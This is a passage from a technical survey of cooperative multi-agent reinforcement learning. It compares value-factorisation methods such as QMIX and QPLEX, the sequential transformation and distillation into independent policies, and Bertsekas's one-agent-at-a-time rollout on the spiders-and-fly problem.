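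Even when the agents choose correctly within a state, a wrong value for that state can affect a choice made one step earlier. Rashid and colleagues showed this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two second steps. In one, the reward is always 7. In the other, the reward is 8 if both agents play B, 1 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The sum of separate agent scores that best fits these last rewards gives 6.5 when both play B, and VDN learned a value of 6.51. Both agents would have played B there and received 8, but because 6.51 is less than 7, agent 1 chose the step with the fixed reward. QMIX learned the correct value and received 8.

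The penalties in a game that Wang and colleagues tested are large enough to mislead QMIX as well.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 6 |

The learners received equal amounts of data on all nine pairs, so insufficient exploration can't explain the results. QPLEX and QTRAN found the pair worth 8, while VDN and QMIX settled on a worse one. QMIX's form favours the wrong choice because its closest fit that ranks action 1 last for both agents has a mean squared error of about 38, compared with 54 for its closest fit that ranks action 1 first. VDN ranks actions by their average payoffs when all pairs are equally common, so it repeats the relative overgeneralisation of independent learners.

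A poor fit can get worse in tasks with several steps, because each update uses the estimated value of the next state. In a two-state task with random exploration, Wang and colleagues found that the values learned by VDN and QMIX grew without limit, while those learned by QPLEX and QTRAN converged.

### Learning that stops at a worse solution

A learner can also fail to find a good joint action that its form allows it to choose. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a test game in which two agents each play A, B or C. They earn 12 if both play A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX learned a value of −12 for both playing A and chose a pair of actions worth 0.

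Hu and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the team's value must rise with every score. The rule prevents an exact match to the table, but it doesn't force the wrong choice. A function that gives 12 to the best pair and −6 to the other eight satisfies the rule and leads both agents to play A. Its mean squared error over the nine pairs is 32, compared with 51 for the closest function that ranks A last.

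The agents' exploration helps explain why QMIX missed this solution. Suppose each agent prefers B or C and chooses at random in 5% of rounds. Exactly one of them plays A about once in 30 rounds, and the team loses 12 each time. They play A together only about once in 3,600 rounds. The agents therefore see almost only losses from A, so they keep avoiding it and rarely play the joint action (A, A) that would change their scores.

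Hu and colleagues removed the restriction on QMIX's weights, so the mixing network could compute any function of the agents' scores. This version learned the whole table correctly and chose the pair worth 12. But an unrestricted network can predict every reward perfectly even when the agents' top-scoring actions don't form the best joint action. Hu and colleagues proved that such solutions are unstable when agents mostly choose their top-scoring actions, so small changes in the scores tend to move the learner away from them. With uniformly random exploration, learning doesn't favour solutions in which the top-scoring actions do form the best joint action. The proof assumes a game with one state and a unique best joint action, and a mixing network flexible enough to fit every reward.

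Without the restriction, searching for the best next joint action also takes more computation. Hu and colleagues avoided that search by updating from the value of the next joint action the team actually took. On three difficult SMAC maps and three football tasks, their method outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. The method also included a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the mixing network's restriction.

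### Results on StarCraft and football

Much of the evidence for value factorisation comes from StarCraft. Rashid and colleagues tested six early battle maps and found that VDN outperformed independent Q-learners on all of them, while QMIX did best overall. QMIX's lead was largest on two maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy. Much of QMIX's benefit came from using the full state. Without the state, its more flexible mixing network did about as well as VDN, or only slightly better, on the two mixed-unit maps tested.

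*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 14 SMAC scenarios, and QMIX again had the highest average win rate. Wang and colleagues then tested QPLEX on 17 scenarios. Its median win rate, averaged over all 17, was at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. QTRAN came last, although it had solved the small games. Wang and colleagues suggest that its soft penalties caused this, because agents that explore by following their own scores collect poor data when those scores don't match the joint values.

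Policy-gradient methods later caught up with value factorisation. In Fu and colleagues' comparison on ten SMAC maps, a PPO method with agent-specific policies matched or beat RODE, a strong value-factorisation method, on nine. On the corridor map, it won 100% of battles, while RODE won 66%. The exception was a map with eight units against nine, where RODE won 97% and the PPO method won 84%. The PPO method also did better than methods built on QMIX and QPLEX in five of six football scenarios, but it did clearly worse in the simplest one, which has only two agents.

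VDN, QMIX and QPLEX remain common starting points for new methods. *QSIM* (2026) adds a correction for overestimated values, which are common in Q-learning because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The correction matched or improved the results of all three methods in every environment tested. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with versions of the three that use larger training batches and updates based on several steps of reward. Comparisons with the original implementations can therefore understate how well the three methods perform.

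### One agent with many action components

The same forms can serve a single agent that makes several choices at once, such as where to move, where to aim and whether to fire. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) tested six ways to handle such choices across 220 configurations, with five runs of each. It combined them with deep Q-learning, PPO and soft actor-critic, a policy method that also rewards randomness. Every component could use the full state, so value factorisation only had to reduce the computation needed for the search.

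The largest discrete task had four components with nine options each, which makes 6,561 joint actions but only 36 separate scores. Learning one output per joint action generally performed worse than the other methods. Flavin and Sen recommend a VDN-style sum as the default because it performed well with all three learning algorithms and needed little extra computation.

The sum was especially useful in PPO's critic. In a small test, each action had two components with five options each. Only one component mattered much at each step, and the state showed which. PPO ended with a reward of 6.7 using a standard critic, and 82 to 89 using critics with a separate value for each component. The test suits VDN particularly well because the reward is a sum of one term per component.

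The version that Flavin and Sen call QPLEX-style did worse with deep Q-learning as the number of options grew, and they advise against it for large action spaces. But its mixing function, unlike that of the original QPLEX, can't assign a separate weight to each joint action. It is closer to QMIX applied to advantages, so its results don't show how the full QPLEX would perform.

Choosing the components in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, performed best overall. It worked best with deep Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which reuse old experience, while PPO did better with a factored critic. Choosing in order also takes longer. A network with one output per joint action can be faster in practice if it fits in memory, because a graphics processor computes all the outputs at once. Flavin and Sen leave open whether the order of the choices matters much.

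## The sequential transformation, which turns one joint choice into a series

VDN, QMIX and QPLEX avoid the search over joint actions by restricting how the agents' scores combine into the team's value. The sequential transformation avoids it without restricting the values, by splitting each time step into n smaller steps and having one agent choose its action in each. The team's problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which a single learner chooses among k actions at a time, so any single-agent method can work on it.

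Bertsekas traces the idea to *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, his 1996 book with John Tsitsiklis. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a method for teams of learning agents, proves that it preserves the team optimum and tests it with PPO.

### One time step as a series of choices

Suppose a multi-agent MDP with n agents is in state s. The transformed process goes through the time step like this:

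1. Agent 1 sees s and chooses a₁. The environment does not move yet. The process enters an intermediate state (s, a₁), which records the state and the choice so far, and the reward is 0.
2. Agent 2 sees (s, a₁) and chooses a₂. The process enters (s, a₁, a₂), again with a reward of 0.
3. The other agents continue in the same way. Agent n sees (s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) and chooses aₙ, which completes the joint action.
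4. The environment carries out the whole joint action. The team receives the original reward r(s, a), and the next state s′ follows with its original probability.

The agents choose their actions one after another, in any order, but still act at the same time. The intermediate states of one time step form an action tree. Its root is the state s, each level corresponds to one agent, and each leaf is a joint action.

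The discount has to change as well, because n small steps now replace each time step. Ye and colleagues set it to γ^(1/n), so that n small steps together discount a reward by γ. For ten agents at γ = 0.95, the new discount is about 0.9949. Each reward also arrives n − 1 small steps after the time step begins, which multiplies every policy's return by γ^((n−1)/n), or about 0.955 in this example. This factor is the same for all policies, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

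### Why the best policy is a team optimum

A policy for the transformed process gives the probability of each action in the states s, (s, a₁), (s, a₁, a₂) and so on. A sequential policy for the original team consists of the same probabilities. The policies therefore correspond one to one, and their returns differ only by the constant factor.

It remains to check that no joint policy can do better than every sequential policy. The chain rule of probability settles this, because it splits any joint policy into a product of single choices:

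π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is one agent's policy, given its predecessors' actions. To find the second factor, we divide the probability that a₁ and a₂ occur together by the probability of a₁. If a₁ never occurs, agent 2's policy after a₁ can be anything. Sequential policies can therefore represent every joint policy, whatever order the agents act in, so an optimal policy of the transformed process is also optimal for the team in the original process.

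Ye and colleagues conclude that any single-agent algorithm proven optimal for MDPs also finds a team optimum when it runs on the transformed process. Tabular Q-learning is one such algorithm, as long as it keeps exploring. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a single agent that splits each large action into a series of small choices. They show that a nearly optimal policy for the series is also nearly optimal for the original problem, even if the environment's behaviour depends on its whole history.

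### What an agent gains from seeing earlier choices

Seeing predecessors' actions does not raise the highest return a fully observed team can reach. Every finite MDP, including the transformed process, has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Suppose that in state s agent 1 always plays action 3, and agent 2 always answers action 3 with action 1. Agent 2 could then play action 1 in s without seeing agent 1's choice. Bertsekas makes the same substitution for each agent in turn, which gives a set of independent policies with the same return.

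Conditioning on earlier actions makes new random policies possible. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, and the team wants to play each winning pair half the time. A sequential team can do this by having agent 1 choose its action with a coin flip and agent 2 play the other action.

Independent agents can't play each of the two winning pairs half the time. If agent 1 plays action 1 with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, the winning pairs have probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. For both to equal 1/2, their product would have to be 1/4. But the product equals p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4. If both agents flip coins, they play all four pairs equally often and earn 0.5 on average.

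Fu and colleagues extend this to a permutation game, in which n agents choose among n actions and each earns 1 only if all their choices differ. Independent agents that always win must play one fixed combination. If agent 1 sometimes played action 1 and sometimes action 2, the other n − 1 agents would have to avoid both, and with only n − 2 actions left, two of them would choose the same one. In a sequential team, each agent can choose at random among the actions its predecessors have left. The team then wins every time and plays all n! winning combinations equally often.

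With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions win. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, sequential policies learned to play all 24, while independent policies always settled on one. Both earned the full reward, so the advantage of the sequential policies was variety, which Fu and colleagues suggest can help with exploration, adapting to new situations and working with human partners.

In Bridge, the game in which two agents cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, sequential policies learned this variety only when the training objective reinforced the first agent's choice alone, then the first two agents' choices together, and so on up to the whole team. Fu and colleagues measured the entropy, or randomness, of the agents' choices at the moment when both stood at the ends of the bridge. Entropy is 0 for a fixed choice and 0.69 for a fair coin flip. It was 0.74 for sequential policies trained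 with this objective, 0.02 for those trained without it, and 0.01 for independent policies.

In a StarCraft battle with two marines against one enemy, a sequential team discovered a tactic that the independent teams never found. The enemy moves toward whichever marine attacks it, so the marines stood still and took turns firing. The enemy ran back and forth between them until it died. Fu and colleagues also report that sequential policies learn more slowly than independent ones, especially in large teams, and recommend them mainly for projects where the final reward isn't the only goal.

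### Equilibria that trap independent learners

Ye and colleagues use sequential policies for a different reason: independent policies can express a team optimum, but gradient methods may fail to find it. They illustrate this with a game whose three equilibria are worth 10, 5 and 1.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −30 | 5 | −30 |
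| Agent 1 plays 3 | −30 | −30 | 1 |

Suppose both agents play action 2 and earn 5. To move toward the pair worth 10, each shifts 1% of its probability to action 1. They both play action 1 in one round in 10,000, which adds 0.001 to their average reward. In almost 2% of rounds, just one of them plays action 1, which subtracts 0.594. Their average falls from 5 to about 4.31, so a policy-gradient method would reverse the change.

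The same thing happens at every Nash equilibrium. Let J be the team's expected return and Θ the parameters of all the agents' policies. A small change of size ε in any direction v changes the return by approximately

J(Θ + εv) − J(Θ) ≈ ε (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

where Dᵢ is the effect of changing agent i's policy while the others stay as they are. Any benefit that requires two agents to change together is proportional to ε² or smaller, so it doesn't appear in this sum. At an equilibrium no agent can raise the return alone, so no Dᵢ is positive. The opposite change, −v, reverses the sign of every Dᵢ, and those reversed values can't be positive either. Every Dᵢ must therefore be 0. The gradient is zero in all directions, which makes the equilibrium a stationary point.

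This argument assumes that the policies change smoothly with their parameters and that the parameters can move in both directions. Most policy networks never give an action a probability of exactly 0, so they can only approach an equilibrium like the one worth 5. Ye and colleagues prove that starting close to a poor equilibrium is enough to prevent agents from learning a better policy. In some games, gradient learning with small steps converges to a worse policy from a region of starting points. Their proof uses a game that pays 1, 2, 3 and so on when the agents choose matching actions and 0 when they don't, so this failure does not depend on large penalties.

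The payoff the agents reach depends on how they start. If both agents in the table begin by choosing at random, action 1 averages −16.7, action 2 averages −18.3 and action 3 averages −19.7, and exact gradient steps lead to a payoff of 10. If both begin by playing action 1 in 30% of rounds, action 2 in 50% and action 3 in 20%, action 1 averages −18 and action 2 averages −12.5, and the same steps lead to a payoff of 5.

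We can find the best pair of actions in the action tree by working backwards from the last agent. If agent 1 plays action 1, agent 2's best reply is action 1, worth 10. The best replies to actions 2 and 3 are worth 5 and 1. Agent 1 therefore compares 10, 5 and 1, and plays action 1.

Gradient learning also becomes easier, because agent 2 can change its reply to one action without changing its replies to the others. Suppose both agents are at the equilibrium worth 5, and agent 1 tries action 1 in 1% of rounds. An independent agent 2 that switched to action 1 would gain 40 points in those rounds but lose 35 in all the others, an average loss of 34.25 points per round. A sequential agent 2 sees agent 1's action first, so it can switch in only those rounds, gaining 40 points in each and losing nothing in the rest. Once agent 2 has learned this reply, action 1 is worth 10 to agent 1, which then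 has a reason to switch too.

The sequential team still has to explore. If agent 1 never tried action 1, agent 2 could not learn the right reply to it, and a bad reply would discourage agent 1 from choosing action 1. The guarantees for single-agent algorithms all require the learner to keep visiting every state that matters, including the intermediate states.

Value factorisation can get stuck in a similar way even if it can represent every value function. Ye and colleagues prove this for all methods that meet the IGM condition, and give an example for QPLEX. Two agents earn −20 if both play action 1, 9 if both play action 2, and 10 if they choose differently. If QPLEX initially ranks the pair worth 9 highest, its closest fit under that ranking values all three good pairs at about 9.67, the average of 10, 10 and 9. Small changes to the scores don't change the ranking, so the learned values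 stay near this fit and the team keeps earning 9. In the action tree, agent 2 would learn to answer action 2 with action 1, and the team would earn 10.

### The size of the action tree

The transformation doesn't make an exact table smaller. At the first level of the tree there are k options, at the second k², and so on down to kⁿ, which gives

k + k² + … + kⁿ = k(kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1)

values for each state of the environment. For ten agents with five actions each, this comes to 12,207,030, a quarter more than the 9,765,625 joint actions. The bottom level alone has one value for every joint action, and the other levels add to it. The total can never reach twice the size of the joint table.

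| Ten agents, five actions each | Joint table | Action tree |
|---|---|---|
| Values in an exact table, per state | 9,765,625 | 12,207,030 |
| Options compared in each time step | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| Outputs of a policy network | 9,765,625 | 5 |
| Choices that must wait for one another | none | 10 in a row |

The transformation greatly reduces the search, because each agent compares only five options at the intermediate state the team has reached, and the team never examines the rest of the tree. Bertsekas describes this as trading complexity in the choices for complexity in the states. This trade works well for methods whose computation doesn't depend on the number of states, such as his rollout method, which evaluates only the intermediate states that come up during play.

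The transformation doesn't reduce the number of trials in the worst case. A team that must find one rewarded combination among 9,765,625 still needs almost five million trials on average. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that the transformation can be undone with very little work. If it made the hardest problems easier, one could take any MDP that needs a series of choices, pack n of them into one joint action, transform it back and solve the same problem with fewer samples.

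Some algorithms may even need more samples after the transformation. Ye and colleagues cite a bound for Q-learning that grows with the number of state-action pairs and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. With ten agents, the discount γ rises from 0.95 to about 0.9949, which multiplies 1/(1 − γ)⁴ by about 9,000. That factor overstates the increase in real experience, because each real time step supplies ten samples of the transformed process, but the bound still becomes much worse. One reason is that rewards arrive only after the last agent chooses. A learner that updates each value once, in the order of play, needs up to ten passes through the same choices before a new reward affects the first agent's values.

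The sequential transformation reduces the amount of learning needed only if the learner generalises, usually with a neural network that applies what it learned in one intermediate state to similar ones. The seventh of ten agents faces 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of earlier actions in every state. If only the sixth agent's action matters to it, these amount to five different situations. A network can learn those five from a small share of the combinations, while a table would treat all 15,625 as unrelated.

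Majeed and Hutter prove a saving of this kind for a method that groups histories together if their actions have nearly the same optimal values. Each action adds a value to match, and the known bound on the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of actions. If the agent instead makes a series of yes-or-no choices, only two values have to match at a time, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

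### T-PPO on matrix games, StarCraft and football

Ye and colleagues combined the transformation with PPO to produce a sequential policy called T-PPO or TAD-PPO-T. A recurrent network summarises each agent's observations so far, and an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each input, adds the predecessors' actions. The critic also receives those actions. All the agents share one network, which takes the agent's identity as an extra input, and most other settings match MAPPO's.

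The simplest test used ten payoff tables for two agents with five actions each. The agents were told in every round which table they were playing. The best payoff in each table was 10, so the highest possible total was 100. Five tables were designed to contain bad equilibria and five were random. A random five-by-five table also has about 2.8 equilibria on average, because each of its 25 entries has a one-in-nine chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. T-PPO found the best pair of actions in all ten tables. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, MAPPO and HAPPO (a version of PPO that updates the agents' policies one after another) each failed on at least one.

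The results on StarCraft were more mixed. The optimality proof does not apply there, because the agents see only part of the battlefield. On six maps that Ye and colleagues examined closely, their method beat MAPPO on four and HAPPO on five. On SMAC's "hard" maps, one level below the most difficult, it performed about as well as MAPPO. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

One of the six maps was designed to trap agents in a poor equilibrium. The agents control three ranged units, called Hydralisks, against three enemy Hydralisks, a weak Zergling and a Baneling, which explodes and damages everything near it. They can prevent the explosion only if all three shoot the Baneling first, but the Zergling is closer. If two agents are shooting the Zergling, the third gains nothing by switching to the Baneling, because it can't stop the Baneling alone and the Zergling would survive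 longer. The sequential method escaped this equilibrium after about four million steps, and MAPPO never did.

On another map, 1c3s5z, the sequential method won almost every battle. MAPPO won fewer, which Ye and colleagues also attribute to a local optimum. But independent policies can succeed on this map. Fu and colleagues' PPO method won 100% of its battles there with agent-specific policies and 97% with one policy shared by all agents. Differences in training may explain part of the gap that Ye and colleagues found.

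In Google Research Football, each player has 19 actions, so four players have 130,321 joint actions. If they choose one at a time, they compare only 76 options in total. The sequential method clearly beat MAPPO in the hardest of three scenarios, a counterattack with four players. HAPPO performed about as well as the sequential method in a scenario with three players but failed in the other two.

Having the agents choose their actions in order slowed training. With three agents, a million steps took 47 minutes, compared with 25 for MAPPO. Picking actions took almost four times as long, but running the game took the same time for both. With ten agents, training took about 2.8 times as long as MAPPO's.

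Like this design, *JointPPO* (2024) splits the joint policy into conditional probabilities and trains it with single-agent PPO. It keeps central control during execution, so it doesn't need to turn the joint policy into independent ones.

### Distillation into independent policies

Many teams can't pass actions from one agent to the next while they act. Ye and colleagues therefore add a second stage, distillation, in which independent policies learn to imitate the sequential one. In a fully observed task, this need not reduce the team's performance. If the sequential policy is made deterministic by always taking the most probable action, each agent can work out its predecessors' actions from the current state and then find its own. The agents need no messages because they all do the same calculation.

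An agent with partial observation can't always work out what its predecessors will do. Ye and colleagues instead train each independent policy to give high probability to the actions the agent took under the sequential policy. They report that the independent policies performed about as well as the sequential one in StarCraft and football.

Imitation can lose much more reward when the sequential policy mixes several good joint actions. In the game that rewards different actions, suppose the sequential team plays each winning pair half the time. Two independent agents that imitate their own parts perfectly will each play each action half the time, and together they will earn 0.5 instead of 1. In the four-agent permutation game, perfect imitation of a policy that plays all 24 winning combinations would reduce the success rate from 100% to 9.4%. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) proves that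 better training can't remove the error whenever the agents' actions are correlated given everything the team knows.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) calls this the strict-product gap and suggests giving all agents the same random signal during execution. In the two-agent game, one coin flip that both agents can see is enough. They play (1, 2) if it lands heads and (2, 1) if it lands tails.

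*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) builds a shared choice of this kind into the policy. The team first picks a hidden "consensus", and each agent's action depends on it, so the agents don't need an order. But the agents can then coordinate only through the consensus. It would need at least 24 values for them to play every winning combination in the four-agent permutation game without mistakes, whereas in a sequential team each agent only needs to see which actions are left.

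When an agent can't observe the whole state, sequential policies can earn more than any independent ones, because a predecessor's action can carry information about the state that a shared random signal can't. Suppose a coin lies on a table, only agent 1 can see it, and the team earns a reward of 1 if both agents name the side facing up. In a sequential team, agent 1 names the side and agent 2 copies it, so they always earn the reward. If they act independently, agent 2 can only guess, even with a shared random signal, and the team earns the reward half the time.

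*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) tries to prevent such losses during training. A sequential policy guides exploration, and independent policies learn from it. The method keeps the sequential policy close to the independent ones so that it can't depend on coordination they can't copy. Across 43 tasks in six environments, the independent policies outperformed other methods with decentralised execution and were competitive with methods that keep central control.

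### Planning in order for agents that act separately

The order can also help a planner that prepares independent policies in advance. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) applies the transformation to teams whose members have different observations and can't communicate. The planner chooses a decision rule for each agent, which assigns an action to every history the agent may have had. The agents later follow these rules at the same time, without seeing one another's actions.

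The number of decision rules grows very quickly. An agent with eight possible histories and five actions has 5⁸ = 390,625 rules, and two such agents have about 153 billion pairs of rules. Peralez and colleagues prove that the planner can choose one agent's rule at a time, in any order, without losing the optimum. The planner takes the earlier rules into account when it chooses the next one, but the agents need no extra information.

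This works for the same reason as in the fully observed case. The best pair of rules consists of the best first rule and its best partner, provided that the planner values the first rule correctly. Peralez and colleagues show that choosing in order reduces the complexity of each planning update from doubly exponential to polynomial, although the planner must look ahead over more steps. On test problems with two agents and with larger teams, their method outperformed earlier solvers that chose all the rules together. *ACPO* (2026) builds on the same equivalence to train agents that can't see their predecessors' actions.

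## One-agent-at-a-time rollout in the spiders-and-fly problem

When agents choose in order, each has only a short list of options, but it still needs a value for each one. An exact table of those values would be even larger than the joint table. Rollout, a planning method, doesn't need a table because it simulates only the options available in the team's current state, but it does require a simulator of the task. Bertsekas (2021), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a team version in which agents improve their choices one at a time.

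### Simulating each option

A rollout policy chooses actions by simulating a base policy, which can be any rule that is quick to simulate, such as a delivery robot driving to the nearest waiting parcel. In each state, the planner simulates taking each possible action and then following the base policy, and adds up the costs. If the task involves chance, it averages the total over repeated simulations. The agent then takes the action with the lowest cost, and the planner repeats the process from the next state.

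Bertsekas counts costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. Let J(s) be the base policy's expected cost from state s, and let C(s, a) be the expected cost of taking joint action a now and following the base policy afterwards. Standard rollout for a team compares C(s, a) for all k^n joint actions. In the one-at-a-time version, the agents choose in order. If b₁, …, bₙ are the actions the base policy would take in s, the choices are:

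1. Agent 1 picks the action ã₁ that minimises C(s, a₁, b₂, b₃, …, bₙ).
2. Agent 2 picks the action ã₂ that minimises C(s, ã₁, a₂, b₃, …, bₙ).
3. The other agents continue in the same way, until agent n picks the action ãₙ that minimises C(s, ã₁, …, ãₙ₋₁, aₙ).

Each agent treats its predecessors' new choices as fixed and assumes that its successors will follow the base policy. This requires n·k comparisons in total. *Data-Efficient Multi-Agent Spatial Planning with LLMs* (2025) applies the method to taxi routing and gives an example with three taxis. The green taxi has already improved its move, so the planner combines that move with each possible move of the red taxi. The yellow taxi chooses last, so the planner uses its base-policy move for now.

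### Ten spiders and one fly

In Bertsekas's main example, a team of spiders hunts a fly on a grid. The fly moves at random. Each spider knows where the fly and the other spiders are, and it can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. The team receives a penalty of 1 for every time step until it catches the fly.

For ten spiders, choosing moves one spider at a time takes 50 comparisons instead of 9,765,625. If each comparison needs 100 simulated hunts and each hunt takes a millisecond to simulate, standard rollout would need about 11 days to choose a single joint move, while the one-at-a-time version would need five seconds.

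Under a simple base policy, every spider takes the shortest path to the fly. With rollout, the spiders try to surround the fly, although the base policy has no rule for doing so. In Bertsekas's sample computations, one-at-a-time rollout did about as well as standard rollout, and both did much better than the base policy.

A smaller version of the problem shows how the spiders come to coordinate. Two flies sit still on a line, and two spiders try to catch both as quickly as possible. Under the base policy, each spider moves toward the nearest surviving fly, going right if the two are equally near. Suppose the flies are at 0 and 10, spider 1 is at 6 and spider 2 is at 8. Both spiders head for the fly at 10, and spider 2 catches it after two steps. Spider 1 is then at 8 and needs eight more steps to reach the other fly, so catching both flies takes ten steps.

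With one-at-a-time rollout, spider 1 first simulates both of its moves. If it goes right, the hunt takes ten steps, as before. If it goes left to 5, the base policy then moves it back one step to the right while spider 2 catches the fly at 10. Spider 1 is then at 6 instead of 8, and the hunt takes eight steps. Spider 1 therefore goes left, away from its nearest fly. Given that move, spider 2 compares eight steps for going right with twelve for going left, and goes right. The spiders repeat this calculation at every step and catch both flies in six steps, the fewest possible.

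### Why the rollout policy is never worse

Bertsekas proves that one-at-a-time rollout never costs more, on average, than the base policy. With two agents, the main step is

C(s, ã₁, ã₂) ≤ C(s, ã₁, b₂) ≤ C(s, b₁, b₂) = J(s)

The right inequality holds because agent 1 chose its best action, ã₁, on the assumption that agent 2 would play b₂. The base action b₁ was one of its options, so ã₁ can't be worse. The left inequality holds because agent 2 then chose its best action given ã₁, and b₂ was one of its options. With more agents, the chain has one such inequality for each agent.

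This shows that the team does no worse than the base policy if it uses the new actions once and then returns to the base policy. In practice it uses rollout at every step, so the proof works backwards from the end of the task, where the two policies have the same remaining cost. Suppose the rollout policy is no worse than the base policy from step t + 1 onward. At step t, the team takes the joint action (ã₁, ã₂) and then continues with rollout, which costs no more than continuing with the base policy. Its total cost from step t is therefore at most C(s, ã₁, ã₂), which is at most J(s). The same argument applies at every earlier step. In the example with two flies, J(s) is 10, C(s, ã₁, ã₂) is 8 and the actual cost of rollout is 6.

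The proof assumes exact expected costs. In a long task, the planner usually stops each simulation early and adds an estimate of the remaining cost. If that estimate is wrong by at most e, the rollout policy costs at most 2e/(1 − γ) more than the base policy, or 40e at γ = 0.95. This bound doesn't depend on the number of agents, and Bertsekas knows of no better one for standard rollout. Neither standard rollout nor one-agent-at-a-time rollout is always better than the other, and the proof doesn't show how close either comes to the team optimum.

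### When agents can't see earlier choices

All agents still need to know the current state and agree on an order, although the order can change between time steps without affecting the proof. They also need to see their predecessors' choices, as Bertsekas shows with a two-agent game. The cost is 0 if the agents choose different actions, 1 if both play 0, and 2 if both play 1. Under the base policy, both play 0, so the cost is 1.

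Agent 1 expects agent 2 to play 0, so it switches to 1. If agent 2 sees this, it stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0. If it doesn't, it expects agent 1 to play 0 and also switches to 1, which raises the cost to 2, above the cost under the base policy. The proof fails in this second case because agent 2 minimised C(s, b₁, a₂) instead of C(s, ã₁, a₂), so its new action may not suit ã₁.

If the spiders can't see each other's choices, they may never catch the flies. Suppose the two spiders on the line start from the same place. Each expects the other to catch the nearer fly, so both head for the farther one. Once they pass the midpoint, the fly behind them becomes the farther one, so both turn around. They move back and forth around the middle forever, although the base policy would have caught both flies. When the spiders choose in order, spider 2 knows which way spider 1 is going and can go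 after the other fly.

Bertsekas suggests replacing the missing messages with predictions. A neural network learns to imitate the choices of one-at-a-time rollout, and each agent uses it to predict what its predecessors will do. All agents can then plan at the same time. With perfect predictions, their choices would match those of one-at-a-time rollout. Alternatively, only agents that strongly affect one another, such as robots working close together, could share their choices.

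### Where improvement stops

One-at-a-time rollout can't improve a base policy that is already an agent-by-agent optimum. In the two-by-two game from the first section, suppose the base policy has both agents play 0, for a cost of 1. Either agent would raise the cost to 2 by switching alone. Standard rollout compares all four joint actions and has both agents play 1, for a cost of 0. Cycling through the agents several times to revise their choices before they act can improve other base policies further, but not this one.

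Bertsekas expects this to be rare when the base policy is a simple rule, because such rules usually leave some agent with an obvious improvement. The problem is more important in policy iteration, which repeats the improvement many times. In each round of exact policy iteration, the current policy's cost is calculated in every state, and then the agents improve their actions one at a time. The resulting policy is the base policy for the next round. An agent keeps its current action if that action ties for best.

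Each round either lowers the cost in at least one state without raising it in any other, or leaves the policy unchanged. The procedure can't return to an earlier policy, and there are finitely many policies, so it eventually stops at an agent-by-agent optimum, which may not be a team optimum.

Value iteration requires less computation per round because it updates the cost estimates after each agent's turn instead of calculating every new policy's cost exactly. Bertsekas proves that a one-at-a-time version also reaches an agent-by-agent optimum if no two policies have the same cost in every state. He has no counterexample for when this condition fails, but he doubts that it can easily be dropped.

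Exact policy iteration is slow even for small teams because it covers every state. *Approximate Linear Programming for Decentralized Policy Iteration* (2023) reports that a standard version took 200 rounds and 485 seconds with two spiders and two motionless flies on a grid of 16 squares. Two spiders can occupy that grid in 256 ways, and ten can occupy it in about 1.1 trillion. Rollout avoids covering every state by planning only for the ones the team reaches.

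### Person-by-person optimality

Bertsekas traces person-by-person optimality, the older name for an agent-by-agent optimum, to Jacob Marschak's 1955 and Roy Radner's 1962 work on the economic theory of teams. They studied people who share a goal but have different information. For example, a sales manager may know the demand for a product while a production manager knows what it costs to make. Each needs a rule for turning their information into a decision. The pair of rules is person-by-person optimal if neither manager could improve the firm's expected result by changing only their own rule.

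Bertsekas assumes that all agents see the same state and remember the same past. The agents can therefore plan with ordinary dynamic programming, but they can still settle on a policy that would improve only if several of them changed their actions together.

This can't happen when the agents choose numbers and the team's cost is a smooth, strictly convex function of them. The only point where no agent can lower the cost by changing its own number alone is then the team optimum. The two-by-two game lacks this structure, as do many tasks with separate options such as left and right.

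### Expecting the base policy or the best reply

Agent 1 would escape the trap in the two-by-two game if it expected agent 2 to play its best reply instead of its base-policy action, but it can do this only if agent 2's best replies have already been computed.

Bertsekas describes a second form of policy iteration that does this by working on the transformed problem, in which each agent's policy can depend on its predecessors' actions. Suppose agent 1 starts by playing 0, and agent 2 plays 0 after either choice. In the first round, agent 1 still expects a cost of 2 from playing 1, so it stays at 0. Agent 2 improves its reply to both of agent 1's actions, including the one agent 1 didn't choose, and now answers 0 with 0 and 1 with 1. In the second round, agent 1 expects a cost of 1 from playing 0 and a cost of 0 from playing 1, so it switches to 1.

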